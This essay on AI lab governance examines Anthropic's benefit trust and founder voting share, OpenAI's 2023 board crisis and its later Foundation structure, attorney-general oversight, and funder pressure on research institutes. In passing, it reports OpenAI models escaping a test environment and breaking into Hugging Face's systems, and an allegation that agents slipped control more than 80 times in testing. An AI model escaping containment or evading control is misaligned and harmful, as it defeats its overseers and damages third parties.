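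Seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority normally directs the Class F share. So four people can decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes. At the end of September, the seven held about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, counting some options, or roughly 9% of the company's value at the offer price.

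Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' votes, because the voting weight of the Class F share adjusts to keep their proportion at 50.1%. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the vote of the Class A holders. This gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private, since a public split would let investors decide.

The founders' votes settle the elections for every board seat except the trust's, where they don't count. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors, to ensure that their views were represented on the board. After the offering, any director outside the trust's seats depends on the founders for re-election. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and Founder LLC can therefore choose every director between them.

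The founder share has a reasonable argument in its favour. A company that has just sold $81 billion of stock will face demands for quick returns, and investors with a majority could replace three directors or vote for resolutions that penalise caution. In the copy of the filing described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. The co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which somewhat weakens their motive to put the share price first. But investors are only one of the groups that a safety trust has to resist. Another is the founders, who run the company and gained more power over it through the offering.

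### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no expiry date. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, reports that the process of ending it starts only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Another 450 days must then pass before the company takes the share back without payment, for a total of about 18 months. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

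Three founders are therefore enough to keep the share in effect, and if only three remained, two of them could direct more than half of the general vote. Several of the founders are around 40, so this could happen in the 2050s. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that founders' extra votes should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders extend them, because the best person to run a company when it goes public may be a poor choice 20 years later. Anthropic's rule does not depend on how well the remaining founders do the job.

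Once the share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms.

This staggering matters most if the trust has lost its power. Suppose the board still has seven seats, in groups of two, two and three. As long as the trust controls four seats, someone who buys every Class A share can win only the other three. If the trust controlled none, the buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority of four. A year's delay might discourage a hostile buyer, but it would also protect weak directors from shareholders with a legitimate complaint. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's shares passing to another holder. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's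 public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no such duty.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the offering, the certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to override the trust. It allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

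Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration statement for the offering that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees presumably take part through their Class E shares.

People discussing the trust sometimes quote a 75% threshold, which Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives as the share of voting power needed to amend the trust's terms between September 2023 and November 2025. An automated check on the same site rates the figure only partly correct, because it excluded some classes of shares and was one of two alternative routes. The other route involved majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. The figure applies to an earlier period and a different set of shareholders, so it doesn't show how secure the trust is now.

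The main changes since 2023 are these:

| | 2023 design | After the 2026 offering |
|---|---|---|
| Directors elected by the trust | One of five, rising to three | A majority of authorised seats |
| Other directors | Elected by ordinary shareholders and investors | In practice, chosen by the founders |
| Founders' special votes | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| Override without the trustees | A growing supermajority of shareholders | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

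An override that depends on founders and employees protects the trust better against outside investors, because it is much harder for them to organise. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and under the 2023 rules a large enough group of such investors could have dissolved the trust's powers.

The employees' vote protects the trust less well against the company's own leaders. The founders need the employees' support, but the company hires and dismisses them, and most of them probably own shares that would lose value if the trust stopped a major product. Employees who think the company is reckless are also more likely to have left. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety, and they could refuse to help the founders remove a check on the founders' own power. The vote works as a safeguard only while enough of these people stay.

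### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its tests suggest that the model can help an amateur attack a power grid, and the safeguards stop most requests for such help but not all. Dario Amodei and the board think the remaining risk is acceptable, especially as a competitor is about to release something similar, but the trustees disagree.

The trustees would first have to find out. Loops says they have a right to advance notice of events such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. An ordinary release might not qualify, so they may have to ask for the test results. With three weeks left, even a polite delay in providing them would hurt the trustees.

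Next the trustees would try persuasion, because they can't block a release. They can't dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can only replace directors. If the four directors in the trust's seats support the release, the trustees can remove them and elect four people who would stop it. The new majority could order a delay, and dismiss Amodei if he refused.

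The trustees would have only days to find four qualified candidates willing to join a board in the middle of a public fight. They have previously taken more than a year to fill one seat. If they found only three candidates, the board could split 3–3, and under a tie-breaking rule like the one in force in October, the chief executive would approve his own release.

If the trustees found all four, the founders would have lost the vote on the board. Their 50.1% couldn't bring back the dismissed directors, because Class F doesn't vote on the trust's seats. The founders could turn to the employees and try to overrule the trust. They would probably describe the trustees as a few outsiders with little technical knowledge who were about to hand the market to a less careful competitor. That argument might well succeed and might even be right.

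A split among the founders would help the trustees, because some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority and a few dissenters might be able to block an override. But if the founders fail to reach a majority on a general matter, the Class F share normally follows the Class A vote, and most public investors would presumably favour the release.

Investors could also sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares if that is less, can bring a claim that its directors failed to balance the required interests. At the offer price, $2 million was about 24,000 shares, so thousands of funds would qualify. Such a suit would probably fail, because the law protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and not plainly irrational. A shareholder who thought the release too dangerous could bring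 the opposite claim, but it would probably fail too. Investors could act faster by selling their shares, and a falling price would put pressure on the employees just before they had to choose a side.

After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's structure does differ from OpenAI's in that the trustees can act only through directors, who must weigh the shareholders' interests. But a board that the trust had just elected could still dismiss the chief executive, and staff with valuable shares could threaten to leave.

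In this dispute, the trustees could prevail in the first week but lose within a month. They would do much better if some of the founders quietly agreed with them. They would also do better by threatening to replace directors than by replacing them, provided that the directors believed the threat, which isn't very credible from a trust that has left seats empty for a year.

The structure works far better if the founders want to delay a release and investors want to hurry it. The trust prevents investors from choosing a majority of the board, and the founders can win any general vote, so nobody outside the company could force the release.

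### Criticism and the designers' replies

Secrecy is the easiest criticism to accept. When loops wrote in October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement that the trust appeared to be party to. Loops pointed out that the voting agreement might even require the trust to elect directors in a certain way. The 2023 accounts summarise the rules, but a summary can omit an important exception. Loops thought the share offering might lead to the documents being published. Anthropic could have published them earlier with little harm, since most of what an AI company needs to keep secret is about its models.

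The designers have a better reply to criticism of the override, which is that such structures are rarely right the first time. Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and said it wasn't ready to offer it as an example to others. If five trustees turned out to be foolish or corrupt, somebody would have to be able to stop them, just as somebody has to be able to remove a bad leader.

However, the same argument included a promise that overriding the trust would become harder as the company gained experience and its technology grew more powerful. Instead, the company has given its founders a new block of votes when its models are the most powerful it has built. These votes may still be harder to use against the trust than the old supermajority, if the employees are independent-minded. But the safeguard now depends on people inside the company, whereas the original design relied on outsiders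 because the company's own leaders might be wrong.

Mowshowitz, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, objects that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. One answer is that trustees choose directors and leave the technical judgements to others. An economist may be a better judge of character than a machine-learning researcher, and a former head of the Federal Reserve has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure. This answer would be more convincing if the trust had used its seats to put safety specialists on the board. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and neither has worked in AI safety research, though Narasimhan has relevant experience running a company that has to prove its medicines are safe before selling them.

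The most serious objection is that the founders may be able to overrule the trustees. Because Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be independent. Its members include Daniela Amodei, who is the president, a co-founder, the chair of the board and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. On the day the shares began trading, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure". He may well mean it. Much of the structure now helps him keep that promise under pressure from investors, but if he changes his mind, the trustees will have to stop him.

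A few changes would make the trustees harder to overrule or ignore. Anthropic could let an outside body, such as a court or a public official, enforce the trust's purpose, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did with the Hershey trust. It could reserve at least one of the five places for someone with recent technical experience in AI safety, and pay that person enough to give up conflicting work. It could require the founders and employees to wait 90 days between proposing an override and voting on it, and publish the trustees' reasons in the meantime. The founders could still win the vote, but employees, the press and the government would know what the trustees had tried to stop.

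## Boards under public supervision: the OpenAI non-profit

OpenAI's non-profit board has used the kind of power that Anthropic's trustees have but have not used. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI set out the non-profit's powers in written commitments. A year later, California sued both the non-profit and the company.

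### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and later set up a for-profit arm to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled that arm, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left that year and nobody replaced them. The remaining insiders were Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The remaining outsiders were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora), Tasha McCauley (an entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a researcher on technology and security).

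The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without notice or a meeting. Sutskever and the three outside directors had the four votes needed on a board of six, whereas a board of nine would have required five.

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, on a video call, with a few minutes' warning. Its public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, who had lost his post as board chair, resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft had hardly any notice.

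By Saturday, Microsoft and several investment funds were pressing for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and take him back, then let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati meant to rehire him. The board offered her job to at least two outsiders, who reportedly turned it down, and then made Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

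On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised in public for his part in the dismissal.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who had reportedly been on the investors' list of candidates, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an investigation.

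### What the board lacked

Altman had no protection from removal, so the directors could dismiss him without a listed ground, and no court could have helped him. But they had done almost nothing beforehand to make the dismissal last.

The directors had no successor who wanted the job on their terms. Murati spent her two days in charge trying to bring Altman back, and the board began looking for someone else only after it had fired him. Candidates had to decide within hours whether to join a company that might have no staff by the end of the week.

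The directors also gave no reason for firing Altman that anyone could assess. An internal memo ruled out malfeasance, which made the phrase about candour sound trivial or evasive. Yet The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents for the directors, alleging that Altman had a pattern of lying, particularly about safety. Even a two-page summary of this material might have made some employees hesitate before signing the letter.

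No senior manager or large investor publicly took the board's side, and by Monday one of its four members had switched sides. The directors also couldn't control job offers to staff from outside. Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so employees could threaten to move there and continue their work. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

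A board could prepare for this by getting investors to promise not to recruit its staff for, say, six months after a change of chief executive. California law makes it very hard to stop employees from joining a rival, so the promise would have to come from the investor. An investor with Microsoft's bargaining power might well refuse.

### Whether the directors acted badly

The directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, which was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a part-time board can't supervise a chief executive who misleads it. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. This also explains the directors' secrecy, because if they believed all that, they would have expected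 him to use any warning to organise against them. He organised quickly afterwards, which suggests they were right.

The board's critics also have a good case. Four directors decided the future of a company with 770 employees without a full inquiry and without hearing from the accused. They also put the mission at risk, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have done the same research with no non-profit overseeing them.

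The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, and noted that the directors had given Altman no opportunity to respond. OpenAI published a summary but no written report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The finding doesn't fully vindicate Altman, since a board may have good reason to dismiss someone without being obliged to. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

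The directors probably had a sufficient reason to act and a very bad plan. Since they lost, nobody can say whether a better plan would have worked when 97% of the staff had signed a letter to keep the chief executive.

### Staff departure as a check on a board

A threat of mass resignation works faster than any lawsuit and needs no clause in the bylaws. It has some merit, because employees see more of a chief executive than outside directors do, and a board that loses nearly all its employees has usually made some kind of mistake. But signatures are hard to interpret. Employees may have signed out of loyalty, for the money, or because their colleagues were watching, and Toner said many feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

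The threat is much weaker when only the safety staff object. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote an open letter to the people responsible for overseeing safety there. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or to work with outside experts, though they are hardly neutral about their own dismissal. OpenAI can carry on without three researchers, and any manager who found them a nuisance would be glad to see them go. They also mention that 394 employees signed a petition for slower AI development. That is about 9% of a staff of roughly 4,500, which is far too few to frighten a board.

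If the board dismissed a popular chief executive today, the staff could still leave for Microsoft, which has rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. Under the October 2025 restructuring, those rights last until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025).

### The structure of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, pushed OpenAI to change the plan. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, and that stake was then worth $130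 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of its percentage stake. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority of seats. A memorandum between Bonta's office and OpenAI sets out the details (California Department of Justice, 2025). The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or issue other shares that vote on directors. However, the Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares.

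A bigger weakness is that the two boards began with almost the same members. A Foundation director who wanted to dismiss the company's board for recklessness would have had to propose removing most of their fellow Foundation directors from it, and probably themselves. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duty to the mission, but the company's own chief compliance officer provides it, with outside lawyers.

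The attorneys general asked for a little separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Delaware's terms require that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors have no seat on the company's board. In September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation's board added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to work at the US testing centre. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced him as a non-voting observer at the company. With him, the Foundation has the two directors Delaware requires. California's terms require the second to be a "current" director, apparently meaning someone already on the board in October 2025, so on a literal reading Christiano doesn't count.

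### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of the Foundation's board supervises OpenAI's safety work. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members and so was helping to supervise himself. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

The committee can now require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Few developers are this specific about who can make such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 companies and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors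 get. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' money. The memorandum doesn't specify who decides whether a question, such as how quickly to train the next model, is a safety question.

The chair has little protection against removal. Both sets of terms name Kolter as the first chair, but neither gives him a fixed term or limits the grounds for replacing him. OpenAI must notify California before changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its members. A Foundation board that wanted a milder committee could therefore appoint a new chair without changing the committee's powers.

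There seems to be no public case of the committee stopping a release against management's wishes. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. His complaint was fair but not conclusive, because a committee with a veto may get its way in private. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, suggests the better standard of judging developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The committee could meet it by publishing, after a short delay, each change it asked for and what the company did.

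In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's best-known power, halting a release, can't prevent an accident during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded safer tests, but it would have needed to know beforehand that the tests were unsafe.

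### What an attorney general can demand

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's non-profit is subject to suit by a public official if its directors neglect its purpose. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state.

California's memorandum adds several specific rights, most of them with a catch:

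| What California's attorney general can do | Limit |
|---|---|
| Get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of the state | Notice is not a veto, so the office would have to go to court |
| Meet Foundation directors twice a year and senior managers every quarter | OpenAI supplies the information and helps to set the agenda |
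| Hire experts at the Foundation's expense | Only to review the transactions that require notice, not a model or a security incident |
| Enforce the terms in the San Francisco courts | A case may last longer than a model stays on the market |

When the office agreed to this arrangement, it relied on what OpenAI told it. The office has lawyers but no machine-learning engineers, and it has no right to test a model or attend the committee's meetings. It can subpoena some of the missing information, but only if it knows what to ask for.

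The attorneys general had the most influence over OpenAI before they signed the restructuring deal, because OpenAI wanted them not to object to it. In September 2025 they used that influence to warn the board about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, as MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reported. After the deal, they had to investigate or sue to put pressure on the company.

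### The lawsuits of 2026

Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding agreement for profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether he was right. During the trial EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit his deal with OpenAI in light of the evidence. Bonta can't end the memorandum without OpenAI's consent, but his promise not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete.

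The Hugging Face attack prompted renewed scrutiny from the attorneys general. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena. Delaware also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November California sued both the Foundation and the company. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on either claim.

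The complaint suggests that an attorney general can find out a lot. It states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. But the attack had already happened, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not answered the attorney general's detailed questions. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

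California could bring both of its claims against an ordinary company with no non-profit above it. The state is treating the Foundation as a co-defendant, rather than using an attorney general's special power over charities to ask a court to make the directors do their duty. The body that should be checking the company therefore now has a reason to be as cautious as the company's lawyers. Any money the state wins from the Foundation would also come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

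The fines may not be large. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. An order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter far more.

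### Elected enforcers

Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, which gives the public some control over them but also gives others a reason to lobby them. In April 2025 non-profits and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered with a letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that attacked critics of the restructuring. The letter went unreported until Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* described it. Both sides were entitled to make their case, but the public could not judge the company's arguments until a journalist had obtained the letter.

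The states also have money at stake. California's memorandum on supervising the charity mentions OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its tax revenue, and the memorandum's first term keeps the company's headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that register there. When Jennings approved the restructuring, Chris Coons, one of the state's US senators, praised the deal for reinforcing Delaware's position in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

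California sued anyway, which is good evidence that OpenAI hasn't captured Bonta's office. But an attorney general can also err in the other direction, by pursuing a famous company for publicity. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's complaint that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The complaint has some merit, since the California Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, referred to serious security incidents at several developers in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The timing of the suit proves little, because although both offices were up for election on 3 November 2026, California waited until afterwards to sue.

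Having many state attorneys general as enforcers helps against lobbying, because a developer that won over one office would still have to deal with the others. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena about its business practices, and Florida had already sued (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). But the attorneys general mostly rely on consumer law, and only Delaware and California negotiated terms over how the Foundation controls the company.

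Those terms also depend on who holds the two offices next. The memorandum has no expiry date, but a new attorney general who was friendly to OpenAI could agree with the company to end it, and the text doesn't require them to announce this first. An attorney general could also keep the memorandum but stop asking difficult questions at the quarterly meetings. Requiring a court to approve any change to the terms after a public hearing would prevent an unannounced cancellation, but an uninterested attorney general could still ignore the reports.

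## Private evaluators and institutes that depend on clients, funders or hosts

The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's non-profit have to negotiate or sue to get what they want. Other outsiders can change an institution's leadership much more easily. A funder, developer or university may have no right to choose an institute's director, but it can tell the board that it will withhold its money, models or building unless the director is replaced. The board then replaces the director by its ordinary procedure, and the minutes record a resignation and a search. An agency that can withdraw an institute's licence has similar leverage. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal do little to prevent such replacements.

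### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Unlike the AI Security Institute, it is a charity, and its trustees appoint the chief executive. The institute has studied responsible AI and ethics, but AI safety is a small part of its work. It depends heavily on public money. In 2024 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funding body, agreed to give it £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

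In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle wanted defence and national security at the core of the institute's work and suggested overhauling its leadership team. Further government investment would depend on the "delivery of the vision" in his letter. He supported paying for the reforms but said he might review the longer-term funding the following year.

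By mid-August, staff had complained about the institute's governance and internal culture to its regulator, the Charity Commission (Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). On 4 September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would leave. By then the Commission had opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Gurr said the next chief executive would build up expertise in defence and national security while continuing work on the environment and healthcare (Research Live's *Alan Turing Institute CEO to depart*).

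Kyle lost his own post in a reshuffle that month, but Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that the institute would probably keep following the government's direction. Kyle's leverage came from the institute's public funding, which his successor now controlled.

Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, became acting chief executive (on 21 January 2026, according to AI CERTs, a weak source). Gurr left in April to chair the competition regulator. George Williamson became chief executive in May, joining from HMGCC, a government centre that builds technology for national security. Both the chair and the previous chief executive had gone within ten months of Kyle's letter. Williamson has since named national resilience as the institute's priority, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*.

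This does not prove that Kyle's letter forced Innes out. She might have left anyway, since 93 members of staff had signed a letter at the end of 2024, months before Kyle wrote his, expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership.

### The government's case

The government had good reasons to think the institute was underperforming. UKRI's early *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended sustained core funding but set conditions on governance. In 2024 another review found a clear need to change the governance and leadership. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) mentioned complaints from researchers and former staff that the institute had little impact and had failed to prepare the government for major developments in AI. The department argued that it was fair for taxpayers to have some say in a body that relied so heavily on them.

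Some of the changes had also started before the minister intervened. In April 2025, three months before the letter, Girolami said that only 22 of the institute's 104 projects would go forward. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* attributes the closure, completion or spinning out of 78 projects to Kyle's demand. Given the earlier announcement, Kyle can hardly have caused most of these cuts, though he may have influenced which projects survived.

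In 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's science but judged its value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission centred on resilience, security and defence. By 30 November a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). That is some evidence that the reforms are working. However, if the reviewers count alignment with the government's priorities as value, an institute can get a better review just by obeying its funder.

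Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Times Higher Education that the country needs a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. He thought defence was becoming almost the institute's only business, though he didn't object to defence work in principle. Managers reportedly told staff that ministers weren't interested in digital society and policy. An institute that drops those subjects is unlikely to embarrass ministers over how the government uses AI.

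Ministers clearly had great influence over the institute, but it is debatable whether they captured it. Defence was among the institute's original subjects, and Kyle made his demands openly. His mistake was to combine a complaint about performance, a new mission and a call for new leaders in one letter that linked them to the institute's funding. The trustees could have judged the complaint on the evidence, but they couldn't consider any of the three without worrying about the budget. UKRI could instead have published its criticisms, set measurable targets and left the trustees to decide whether Innes was the right person to meet them.

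### What a funder's departure would cost

An example shows why trustees give in. Suppose an institute spends £10 million a year. Rent, computing contracts and other fixed costs take £3 million, and the other £7 million pays 70 staff £100,000 each. It also has £3 million in reserve. If a funder leaves, the institute can cut jobs at once or use its reserve while it looks for a replacement.

| Funder's share of the budget | Annual gap | Jobs lost if staff cuts fill the gap | How long the reserve would fill the gap |
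|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1 million | 10 of 70 | 36 months |
| 20% | £2 million | 20 of 70 | 18 months |
| 40% | £4 million | 40 of 70 | 9 months |
| 60% | £6 million | 60 of 70 | 6 months |

If the search for a new funder takes *T* years, the institute can survive without job cuts as long as the departing funder's share is no more than

*R* / (*B* × *T*),

where *R* is the reserve and *B* the annual budget. With a one-year search, the limit is 3/10, or 30%. Doubling the reserve to £6 million raises it to 60%.

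The formula assumes that the other funders stay, but funders who read the same newspapers and sit on the same panels may well leave together. If a funder providing 20% of the budget left and the funders of half the remainder followed, the gap would be 60% of the budget.

When a funder that provides 60% of an institute's income threatens to withdraw unless the director is removed, the trustees have to weigh the director's job against 60 other jobs. Their legal duty is to the charity, not its chief executive, so giving in may be the responsible decision. The threat therefore works on honest trustees at least as well as on weak ones. It works less well when the funder also needs the institute, for example because nobody else can do the research.

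### The Future of Humanity Institute

A host can control an institute even when the institute has plenty of money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study large-scale risks, including those from advanced AI. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so it could not hire or raise funds without the university's cooperation. According to the institute, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Bostrom left Oxford.

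A lack of donors doesn't explain the closure. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended grants of more than £13 million to the institute over several years. The university said only that it had considered how best to organise its research. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers, wrote in its final report that his colleagues had invested too little in university politics and in their relationship with the faculty. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The episode probably hurt the institute, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

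There is no public sign that the faculty wanted to change the institute's conclusions, so this wasn't capture. A university is entitled to stop hosting a group it finds hard to manage. But a hiring freeze is especially effective at preventing succession, because an institute that can't recruit can't bring in a future director. One of the institute's teams, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become a separate non-profit in 2021 and survived. Institutes that depend on a host would be safer if they agreed on exit terms at the start, such as a year's notice and the right to take their grants, data and name with them.

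### METR and Apollo Research

Private evaluators rely on developers for access to models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluations usually happen when developers opt in, or commission and pay for them. Developers have also reportedly withheld model details and set very short deadlines.

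METR began in 2022 as a team that Beth Barnes led inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent the following year. It has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. As an American charity, METR has to file a public tax return that lists the names and pay of its directors and senior officers. The public version doesn't have to name donors, and the form has no question about how the charity would replace its head.

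Refusing payment makes METR harder to influence, but a developer can still stop participating. Losing one of five developers would be worse for METR than losing one of five funders, because another donor can replace the money but nobody else can provide that company's unreleased models. A developer that dislikes METR's head can reduce access without saying why, in the hope that METR's board will consider appointing someone more diplomatic.

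Apollo Research, a London evaluator that tests whether models deceive their users, also started inside another organisation. Marius Hobbhahn and his co-founders set it up in 2023 with the charity Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor gives a new project a legal home and takes responsibility for its money, which spares the founders administrative work. But the sponsor can end the arrangement, so a young evaluator may depend on its host as well as on donors and AI developers.

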